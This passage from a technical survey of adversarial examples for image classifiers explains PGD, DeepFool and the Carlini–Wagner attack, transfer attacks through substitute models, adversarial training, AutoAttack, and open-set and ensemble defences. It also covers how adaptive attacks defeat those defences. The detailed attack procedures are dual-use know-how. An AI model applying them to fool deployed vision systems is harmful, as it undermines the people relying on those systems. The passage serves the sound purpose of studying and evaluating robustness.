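The projection Π moves a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity limit, it clips each entry of the change to the limit. For an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole change. For example, if the change has length 1.25 and the limit is 1, every entry is multiplied by 0.8. An L2 attack also normally steps along the gradient instead of its sign. In the software library that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents, the basic iterative method is L-infinity PGD that starts from the original image.

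Mądry's group started from a random point within the limit instead, so they could run the attack several times and keep the best result. For a few images they tried 100,000 starting points each. The runs ended at many different places, and the changes they produced were almost at right angles to each other, but the final losses were nearly the same. The group conjectured that PGD finds adversarial examples about as strong as any that an attack using only gradients can find. This later turned out to depend a good deal on the step size and the loss function.

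### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

PGD searches within a limit that somebody has to choose in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to estimate how far an image is from the nearest point with a different label. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is school geometry. The score is f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is where the score is zero, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to it, along w. This gives:

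distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

step = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

The function f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 gives the point (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20/5 = 4, and the shortest step to it is −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). This step leads to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. DeepFool multiplies the step by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which leads to (0.552, 0.736) and a score of −0.4.

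A sign step changes both coordinates by the same amount, so it must change each by 20/7 ≈ 2.86 to reach the boundary. Its L2 length is 4.04, slightly more than the 4 of DeepFool's L2 step, but its L-infinity length is 2.86, less than the 3.2 of DeepFool's step. The sign step is the shortest in L-infinity distance, and DeepFool's step is the shortest in L2 distance. DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which takes the sign step when the model is linear.

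The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with the linear function that matches its scores and gradients at the current point. It steps to the boundary of that function and repeats the process from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and steps towards the nearest. Suppose an image is classified as "cat", and the scores for "dog" and "truck" are lower by 4 and 6. If the gradients of these two gaps have lengths 1 and 3, the estimated distances are 4/1 = 4 and 6/3 = 2, so DeepFool steps towards "truck" even though "dog" has the higher score.

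DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds, but each round requires a gradient for every class. On a CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with 0.18 seconds for the one-step method and over 50 seconds for the L-BFGS search from 2013. DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector, against 12% for the one-step method and 2.4% for L-BFGS. The one-step figure is somewhat inflated because a single ε had to fool 90% of the images, so it was larger than necessary for the easy ones.

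Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that the choice of attack can change conclusions about training on adversarial examples. They gave the same CIFAR-10 network five more rounds of training on DeepFool examples. The distance needed to fool it rose by about 40%, and its test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2%. Training on one-step examples instead raised the test error to 21.2%, and in several cases it made networks easier to fool. They suspected the one-step changes were too large, and when they doubled or tripled the size of the DeepFool changes, the benefit shrank as well. Goodfellow's group had found that one-step examples help, but had included them in the loss from the beginning of training, so the two results don't really contradict each other.

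At each step, DeepFool moves toward the decision boundary that looks closest from its current point, so it can miss a closer one in another direction. On a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, whose designers had believed its distances were close to the minimum.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the form of the 2013 search, with a penalty for distance and a penalty for not having the target label, but replaced the second penalty. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises:

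‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·g(x′)

g(x′) = max(largest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

The function g is a margin loss. For the cat picture with target "truck", the logit of "truck" is 0 and the largest other logit is 2, so g starts at 2. If κ is 0, g falls to 0 when the logit of "truck" reaches that of "cat", and after that only the distance term matters. If κ is 5, g keeps falling until the logit of "truck" is 5 above the next highest, which makes its softmax probability e⁵, or about 148, times that of the next class. The attacker can use κ to set how confident the misclassification will be, but a higher κ requires a larger perturbation.

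The attack runs as follows:

1. Write every pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1). This always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change w freely and still gets a valid image.
2. Minimise the sum for a fixed c with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.
3. If the result has the target label, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one. Continue by binary search and keep the closest success.
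4. Round each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels. If this spoils the attack, adjust single pixels until the target label returns.

The constant c sets how much the label matters compared with the distance. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The smallest c that works is usually close to the best choice, and for 98% of the images it gave a distance within 30% of the shortest.

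All this takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image, although 1,000 steps per round would usually have been enough. They report that their L2 attack was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but that no attack took more than a few minutes.

The L-infinity distance needs a different penalty. It depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so an optimiser that reduces the change to this pixel lets the change to another grow, and alternates between them. The L-infinity version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

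The attack improved on earlier ones by a large margin in L2 distance but only a small one in L-infinity distance. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, its average L-infinity distance was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the iterated sign method, and the iterated method did slightly better when each attack could choose its easiest target. The paper also claims that changing only the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet photograph any desired label. On average, though, a change that small was enough only for untargeted attacks, which needed 0.004, or about one brightness level. Random targets needed 0.006 and the least likely class 0.01, which are still tiny changes, and the attack never failed.

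### Why the attack uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the second penalty, including the margin between the softmax outputs and the same margin between the logits. On MNIST with random targets, the attack succeeded on 44% of the images with the softmax version and on all of them with the logit version.

They explain this by looking at the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. Along this line, the target's logit rises at a nearly constant rate, but the softmax output stays almost flat near the original image and then rises sharply. For one loss computed from the softmax output, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original and about a half near the adversarial example. c therefore has to be enormous for the search to move at all. Once the image leaves its starting point, the label term outweighs the distance term, and the search moves greedily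 toward the target label, however much that changes the image.

A defence called defensive distillation had exploited the same weakness by accident. It trains a first network with all the logits divided by a "temperature" T, typically 100, before softmax. It then trains a second network of the same shape, with the same division, to reproduce the first one's softmax outputs. The second network is used without the division. The inventors reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

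The second network compensates during training by making its logits about 100 times larger. If the logits for the cat picture become 200, 100 and 0, the softmax output for "cat" is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The loss is then zero and its gradient is zero or nearly so, so an attack that follows this gradient makes no progress, even though the boundary between the classes may be as close to the picture as before. The differences between the logits are still usable, and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time on distilled networks. The average L2 distance for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is larger than the paper's verdict of "almost no value" suggests, but a perturbation of 0.60 is still very hard to see. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 did not change the distance.

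Researchers now call this effect gradient masking: the defence hides the direction in which to search without removing the adversarial examples.

### Attacks through a substitute model

A transfer attack needs a substitute network, which attackers can train without the target's training data. They send their own inputs to the target, record the labels it returns and train the substitute on these pairs.

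These attacks can work with few queries. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes substitutes with eight hidden layers and over 100,000 parameters, trained on 2,000 labels from the target. A substitute only has to respond to small changes in the input much as the target does, so it can work even though it is not an accurate copy. When a substitute's adversarial examples transferred badly, its gradients also matched the sign of the target's at fewer pixels. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on commercial classification services with 800 queries each. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

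A higher κ makes these attacks more reliable. With κ = 0, the target class barely leads on the substitute, so a slight difference between the two networks can restore the original label. With κ = 20, the networks would have to differ much more. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and used examples made on one to attack the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. Against a distilled network, reaching that rate required κ = 40. The 2013 experiments had already shown that enlarging finished perturbations helps them transfer, and κ has a similar effect during the search.

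These attacks bypass gradient masking because the attacker never uses the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing any proposed defence with high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network. Passing this test proves little, though, because the outcome depends heavily on the choice of substitute network, as the results for adversarially trained networks show.

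### Adversarial training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues described attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and δ is any perturbation within the limit. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the δ with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that make this loss low. In practice, this is done through adversarial training with PGD, which runs PGD on every image in a batch before each parameter update. If PGD takes seven steps, as it did on CIFAR-10, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

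One-step examples take much less computation to generate, but with large perturbations they don't work as a substitute for PGD. The one-step method produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can learn to recognise them and remain just as vulnerable to PGD. A network that is big enough to classify ordinary digits may also be too small to classify them with a margin around each one. When Mądry's group trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned the same class to every image.

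For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network, a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers, against changes of up to 8/255. The table shows its accuracy on test images under different attacks with the same limit.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, from a separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
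| PGD, 7 steps, from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the substitute network. Examples made on an ordinary network barely reduce the defended network's accuracy. Testing only with those would wrongly suggest that the problem was nearly solved, because an attacker with access to the parameters can get more than half the images misclassified. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, since the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

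On MNIST, where the limit was 0.3, the network kept 93.2% accuracy against an attack with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% against the strongest attack in the paper, which used 100 steps and 20 random starts. This was strong experimental evidence, and it has lasted much better than the evidence for most other defences of the period. Mądry's group also presented their method as a route to a guarantee against all attacks within the limit, but a guarantee would require training to find the worst δ for every possible image. PGD finds only a bad δ, which may not be the worst, and training applies it only to the training images.

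### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of defences, mostly tested with PGD or weaker attacks using settings they chose themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to remove that choice. They blamed many inflated results on the usual PGD attack's fixed step size and its use of the ordinary training loss. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which can't change any label, made PGD far more effective, just as with defensive distillation.

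Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- The first is a version of PGD, called APGD, on the usual loss. It begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best image so far.
- APGD also runs on a new loss, aimed at nine target classes in turn.
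- FAB is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The new loss, in its untargeted form, is:

−(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

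For a cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If the logits are 200, 100 and 0, it is −100/200, which is also −0.5. A defence can therefore no longer weaken the attack by scaling up its logits, whether on purpose or not.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10%. They rightly described it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack tests plain classifiers, so a system that can reject inputs needs an attack that takes rejection into account.

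AutoAttack is still the standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. The older methods are also still used. The test suite in *Auto-ART* (2026) includes the one-step method, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended models. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against it (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard in July 2026. The table gives the highest figures from that analysis, with the 2017 result for comparison.

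| Model | L-infinity limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD) |
| CIFAR-10, top entry in VanillaBench | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% (AutoAttack) |
| ImageNet, top entry in VanillaBench | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% (AutoAttack) |

The CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so the analysis may leave out better models. Papers from 2026 differ on which model is best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first, and *Auto-ART* calls a model with 70.69% state of the art.

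Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved substantially, and by more than the scores show, because AutoAttack is a harder test than 20 steps of PGD. But the best CIFAR-10 model in the table still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. It gets 6.4% of the images wrong without any attack, and the attack adds another 18%. The ImageNet model was tested with perturbations half as large, so its score is not comparable with the other two.

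Models with the defence have also remained less accurate on clean images than models without it. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data reaches 99.5%, about six points more than the most robust one. On average, the CIFAR-10 models defended at 8/255 scored 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

All these numbers apply to one perturbation size, and they fall quickly at larger sizes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller CIFAR-10 network with PGD training had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Every defence must fail at some size, because the change destroys the content of the image. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change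 each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square.

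## 2015–2017: Confident answers to unfamiliar images, and over-generalisation as a suspected cause

The attacks described so far start from a real image and try to stay close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) dropped both conditions in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for any image that a network would assign to a given class with high confidence. They had hoped the results would look like the class, but most looked like static or abstract patterns. These "fooling images" are a clear early demonstration of over-generalisation, which some researchers came to suspect also causes adversarial examples.

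### Fooling images

Nguyen's group made most of the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class. In each round it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random and runs it through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's current best image, the copy replaces that image.

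They represented the images in two ways. In the direct version, every pixel starts as random noise and changes independently. In the indirect version, the algorithm evolves a small function that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours regular patterns. For example, a sine of the vertical coordinate gives horizontal stripes. People had already used the indirect version to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked, so recognisable objects were possible here too.

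| Network | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Noise | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Noise | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

LeNet is a small convolutional network that misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary test digits. On ImageNet, noise images usually failed to get high confidence, but they reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The 88% confidence for patterns is about what AlexNet gives natural photographs. Gradient ascent starts from a nearly blank image and repeatedly changes it to raise one class's softmax output. This produced a third kind of mostly unrecognisable image, which reached 99.99% confidence.

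The patterns shared features with the classes the networks assigned them. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images repeated one such element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the share was about 20%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. So the networks were responding to class features, even though the images as a whole resembled nothing in the training set.

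Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class, training a new network and evolving new images against it. On MNIST they repeated this for 15 rounds, until the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable, human-bred pictures into the extra class. It had learned to recognise this generator's images, which is much narrower than learning to reject unfamiliar images.

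Their explanation matches the two-moons picture. The region a classifier assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that training images occupy, and the classifier can be very confident about a point deep inside that region. They distinguished this from adversarial examples, which they pictured as natural images pushed just across a boundary. *Fitted Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction, naming overgeneralisation as a significant factor behind fooling images and explicitly setting aside small changes to training examples.

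### OpenMax

A confidence threshold can't reject an image that gets 99% confidence. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed OpenMax, which uses the whole pattern of logits. It is a method for open set recognition, the task of classifying inputs when some may come from classes absent from training.

A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logit for "hammerhead", but also those for other sharks and for whales, and it does little for "baseball". A fooling image raises the one logit that the search rewards and leaves the related ones out of proportion. OpenMax measures how unusual the pattern is:

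1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is a list of 1,000 numbers for an ImageNet network.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. This gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier for the class.
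3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits. Reduce each of these logits by a share that grows with the outlier probability and shrinks with the class's rank.
4. Add up the amounts removed, use the total as the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and apply softmax. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 6, 2 and 1, so ordinary softmax gives 98% for "cat". These logits are so unlike the average for cats that the outlier probability is 0.9. For simplicity, we revise only the top logit and ignore the discount for rank. This moves 90% of the "cat" logit to "unknown", leaving 0.6 for "cat" and 5.4 for "unknown". Softmax then gives 95% for "unknown".

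Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 images from 360 unfamiliar categories and 15,000 fooling images supplied by Nguyen's group. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was much better at rejecting fooling images than unfamiliar objects, because many unfamiliar objects resemble a known class. For example, one picture of an underground train was labelled "streetcar".

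OpenMax measures distance between logits, so an adversarial example can be almost identical to its original in pixels and still count as far away. In one case a slightly changed hammerhead got the label "scuba diver". Its logits did not fit the pattern for scuba divers, and OpenMax rejected it. (After a slight blur, OpenMax accepted the same image as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79.)

If the attacker aims for "great white shark" instead, the method fails. The two sharks have similar average logits, so an image that still looks like a hammerhead already has roughly the right pattern for a great white. Bendale and Boult predicted this failure and left adversarial images out of their measurements because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. Random pairs would mostly be far apart, so the method would reject most of those images, but it would accept images made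 from the closest pairs.

This is a serious gap, because an untargeted attack often ends at a similar class, as with the sled dogs that Kurakin's group described. Distant targets are harder to reach. Bendale and Boult argue that an attacker would have to keep the other 999 logits in proportion as well, which leaves far fewer usable images. But the logits are smooth functions of the pixels almost everywhere, so an attacker who knows about OpenMax can add a term to the loss that penalises distance from the target's average. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that OpenMax does not improve the network's features for detecting unknown inputs. It can only use whatever separation between classes ordinary training produces.

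### Reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity

Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, tried to find the regions that the training data occupy more directly. A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to restore images after someone has added noise to them. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, for small amounts of noise, the change it makes to an input points towards places where training data are denser. Near a peak of that density the autoencoder should change almost nothing. Spigler turned this into a score between 0 and 1:

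c(x) = exp(−(α/D)·‖r(x) − x‖₂)·Γ(x)

Here r(x) is the autoencoder's output, D is the number of pixel values and α sets how strict the score is. The autoencoder also changes an input little when it lies at the bottom of a trough in the density, so the factor Γ(x) uses the curvature to lower the score there. The system multiplies every softmax output by c(x), so an unfamiliar input gets low confidence for all classes.

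Spigler compared this system with a plain convolutional network and with COOL, an earlier design that gives each class ten competing output units and reports high confidence only when they agree. A small generator network tried to produce unrecognisable images that each system would accept with 90% confidence. The test used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images the same size as those in MNIST. A correct answer counted towards accuracy only if it also reached 90% confidence, so a system could not do well by never being confident.

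| System | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attempts that succeeded | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.23% | 100% | 90.91% | 100% |
| COOL | 98.1% | 34.5% | 87% | 0% |
| Autoencoder score | 98.11% | 0% | 77.8% | 0% |

The MNIST result is impressive, but on Fashion-MNIST the autoencoder score rejected many more ordinary images than COOL did, with no benefit in return. The generator also attacked the classifier's outputs before the score had scaled them, so the attack did not take the defence into account. When Spigler attacked the scaled outputs on MNIST, with a threshold of 99%, 1% of attempts succeeded against the autoencoder score and none succeeded against COOL.

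Spigler's score works well against images that are far from any digit, but he did not test it on small perturbations, which leave an image close to a digit. The formula suggests that these would be a problem. Suppose the autoencoder perfectly removed a change with an L2 distance of 2.05, the average for Carlini and Wagner's adversarial digits. With Spigler's MNIST setting of α = 20, the first factor would be exp(−20 × 2.05/784), or 0.95. Unless Γ lowered the score, a confident misclassification would still pass the 90% threshold.

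### The hypothesis

Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, linked the two problems explicitly. They proposed that "a possible cause" of adversarial examples is that models make decisions over the whole input space, including parts that the training set does not represent. As an argument, this runs:

1. The training data cover only a small part of the input space.
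2. The network assigns a known class to every point in that space, often with high confidence.
3. Adversarial examples lie in the part that the training data do not cover.
4. Therefore adversarial examples are a product of over-generalisation, and a classifier that rejects the uncovered part will reject them.

There are about 10²³⁶ possible 28 × 28 images in which every pixel is either black or white, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. Spigler points out that someone who picked images at random would almost never get a recognisable one.

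The second premise is partly built in, and the fooling images strongly support its claim about high confidence. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also lists the requirement that output probabilities sum to one, along with linearity, among the causes it at least partly verified.

The argument depends on the empirical claim in its third premise. Fooling images are no evidence for that claim, because they are far from the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had instead treated adversarial examples as failures to generalise very close to the training data. If the training data counts as covering the region immediately around it, the third premise is false.

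Testing this premise requires a definition of "covered" that does not depend on where the network makes mistakes. Otherwise anyone can call a misclassified point uncovered, and the premise cannot be refuted. One could fix a model of the training distribution in advance, set it to accept 99% of fresh test images, and then look for adversarial examples. If a large share of them fell inside the accepted region, including those an attacker had searched for there, the premise would fail for that definition. Someone defending the premise could reply that the model of the distribution was poor, so one failure would not be conclusive, but repeated failures with different models would be much stronger evidence. The premise would gain support if a detector that had not trained on adversarial examples rejected them at a low false positive rate, and continued to do so against adaptive attacks.

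The over-generalisation hypothesis is partly compatible with the linear explanation. A linear score keeps rising as an input moves away from the boundary, even where there are no data, and Nguyen's group cited the analysis by Goodfellow and colleagues to explain why the regions of high confidence are so large. The two accounts differ more in their practical advice. The linear account suggests changing how the network responds near the training images, as adversarial training does, while the over-generalisation account suggests teaching the network to reject some inputs, which Abbasi and colleagues later attempted with their augmented classifier.

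### An ensemble of specialists

A year before they stated the hypothesis, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) treated adversarial examples as an open set problem in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. They noted that OpenMax misses attacks that change the label to a similar class. When the fast gradient sign method changes an image's label, the new label usually comes from a small group of classes that depends on the original one, and Abbasi and Gagné tried to use this pattern to defend against attacks.

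They made 5,000 adversarial examples from training images, 500 per class, and recorded the wrong labels in a confusion matrix, with one row for each true class. The method uses each row to divide the classes into two subsets. It starts the first subset with the most common wrong label and adds the next most common until the subset accounts for at least 80% of the confusions. The remaining classes form the second subset. Suppose the network labels adversarial dogs "cat" in 45% of cases, "horse" in 25%, "deer" in 15% and something else in the rest. The running totals are 45%, 70% and 85%, so the first subset is cat, horse and deer, and the second contains the other seven classes, including dog.

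With K classes, this gives 2K subsets. Abbasi and Gagné trained one specialist network on each subset, using only images of its classes, and added a generalist trained on all classes. For MNIST or CIFAR-10, that makes 21 networks. Each class belongs to exactly one of the two subsets from each row, so ten specialists are trained on it. Including the generalist's vote, a class can get at most K + 1 = 11 votes.

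The voting rule works as follows:

1. Each network votes for the class to which it gives the highest probability.
2. If some class gets all K + 1 of its possible votes, average the softmax outputs of the networks that voted for it.
3. If no class does, average the outputs of all 2K + 1 networks.
4. Reject the image if the highest averaged probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

For an ordinary image of a dog, the 11 networks trained on dogs should all predict "dog", and their average confidence will be high. The ten specialists not trained on dogs must still choose one of their own classes, but the rule excludes their outputs. If even one of the 11 predicts another class, the rule averages all 21 outputs, and ten fully confident votes for "dog" contribute only 10/21, or 48%, to the average.

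Abbasi and Gagné used adversarial examples to design the ensemble but not to train it. They tested it with one-step, DeepFool and L-BFGS examples made on a separate network, so these were transfer attacks that did not take the ensemble into account. The ensemble gave most of the examples it misclassified a confidence below 0.5, while a single network and an ensemble of five ordinary networks were more often confident in their mistakes. Clean MNIST digits kept their high confidence, but some correctly classified clean CIFAR-10 images dropped below the threshold. This is to be expected from a rule that requires unanimity, since the network used to make the attacks classified only 8,152 of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

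### The 2020 version and its bound

*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020) kept the design but changed some details. The first subset in each row now contains the classes with an above-average share of the confusions, and the ensemble drops duplicate subsets, so it has M ≤ 2K + 1 networks. A class wins outright if it gets ⌈M/2⌉ votes (M/2 rounded up), which is again 11 for 21 networks. Otherwise the ensemble averages all M outputs as before.

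They also derived a limit on the confidence when no class wins outright. The leading class then has m votes, where m < ⌈M/2⌉ and therefore m < M/2 + 1/2. Each vote contributes at most 1 to the sum, so the average is at most m/M, which is less than:

0.5 + 1/(2M)

For M = 21 the bound is 0.524, and on this basis they fixed the threshold at 0.5 for every dataset. The proof leaves out the small probabilities that the remaining networks may give to the leading class, but a fuller count for 21 networks gives a slightly tighter bound. Ten of the networks do not know the class and give it exactly zero. If ten of the other 11 vote for it with certainty and the last prefers another class, the last can give the leading class at most 0.5, so the average is at most 10.5/21 = 0.5. Any disagreement among these 11 therefore leads to rejection, so an attacker has to make all of them vote for the same class.

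The table shows the share of transferred adversarial examples that each system accepted with a wrong label. The clean columns cover ordinary images that the system either mislabelled or labelled correctly but rejected.

| System | MNIST, one-step | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, DeepFool | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, one-step | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 48.21% | 41.5% | 88.68% | 0.84% | 59.37% | 12.11% |
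| Five ordinary networks | 24.02% | 28.5% | 72.73% | 1.1% | 36.59% | 18.5% |
| Specialists | 18.58% | 24% | 54.24% | 0.73% | 25.66% | 21.25% |

The specialists did best against every attack, but five ordinary networks with their own threshold achieved much of the same reduction. More than half of the DeepFool digits got past the specialists, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade them. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the specialists did nine percentage points worse than a single network, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a "small increase".

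Abbasi and colleagues argued that an unaware attack can hardly win every vote. If an attacker turns a dog into a cat, at least one specialist covers dogs but not cats, so the networks that cover dogs cannot all vote "cat". The voting rule doesn't require them to, however, because "cat" wins outright when all 11 networks that cover cats vote for it, whatever the others vote. Fooling all 11 is harder than fooling one, but nothing in the construction rules it out.

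They also ran white-box attacks. An iterated sign attack with ten steps succeeded against the specialists on 13.63% of MNIST images and 34.20% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.84% and 93.93% for a single network. But this attack only lowers the probability of the correct class, without steering the networks towards the same wrong class, as an attack must to get past the voting rule. A targeted version does this, but they ran it for only two steps.

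### Winning every vote

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already run the more demanding test on the original ensemble, as part of a study that also covered other combined detectors. Their attacker had the parameters of all 21 networks and knew the voting rule. They chose a random target class t for each image and adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to minimise:

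‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

J is the penalty that falls as network Fⱼ gets closer to predicting label t, and the sum includes only the networks that can output t. He and colleagues drew 100 MNIST test images at random and attacked those that were correctly classified. The attack succeeded on all of them, and every network that could vote for the target did so. The average L2 distance was 2.50, which they report as 81.2% more than for a single classifier.

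That increase may be overstated. It implies a distance of about 1.38 for the single classifier, the figure they report for an undefended MNIST network elsewhere in the study, where the attacks seem to be untargeted. Attacks with random targets are harder, and Carlini and Wagner needed a distance of 1.76 for them on their own undefended MNIST network. The ensemble's 2.50 is about 42% higher than that. By either measure, the ensemble makes attacks somewhat harder, but the changed digits remain easy to read.

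The ensemble performed worst when the random target was a class commonly confused with the true class, although its design should have helped most in those cases. The 33 attacks of this kind needed an average distance of only 1.86.

The result has a small gap because He and colleagues took the ensemble's confidence to be the share of networks that vote for the winner, whereas Abbasi and Gagné averaged the softmax outputs. A network can vote for a class with a probability below 0.5, so a unanimous vote doesn't quite guarantee acceptance under the original rule. An attacker can close the gap by using the margin κ to require a larger lead, which would need a somewhat larger perturbation. With ten classes, a lead of 2.2 in the logits pushes the softmax output above 0.5, because e^2.2 is slightly more than 9, the number of other classes.

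Abbasi and colleagues partly checked this in the 2020 paper with an adaptive transfer attack. They built a second specialist ensemble, used the Carlini–Wagner attack to make adversarial examples for it from 100 MNIST images, and submitted them to the defended ensemble. The defended ensemble rejected 74% of the examples and accepted 26% with a confidence above 0.5, though some of the accepted examples were so distorted that a person might misread them too. They did not report a Carlini–Wagner attack with access to the defended ensemble's parameters.

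He et al. skipped CIFAR-10 because the networks Abbasi and Gagné described for it were so inaccurate that the ensemble had low confidence even on ordinary images. The adaptive result therefore covers only MNIST.

This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than against the defence. The specialists learned from different classes but shared many training images, and adversarial changes often transfer between networks with that much in common. Agreement among the specialists is a poor measure of whether the training data cover an input, so an attack that makes them agree does not show that the third premise is false.

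## 2017: Detectors built around known attacks, and how they fared

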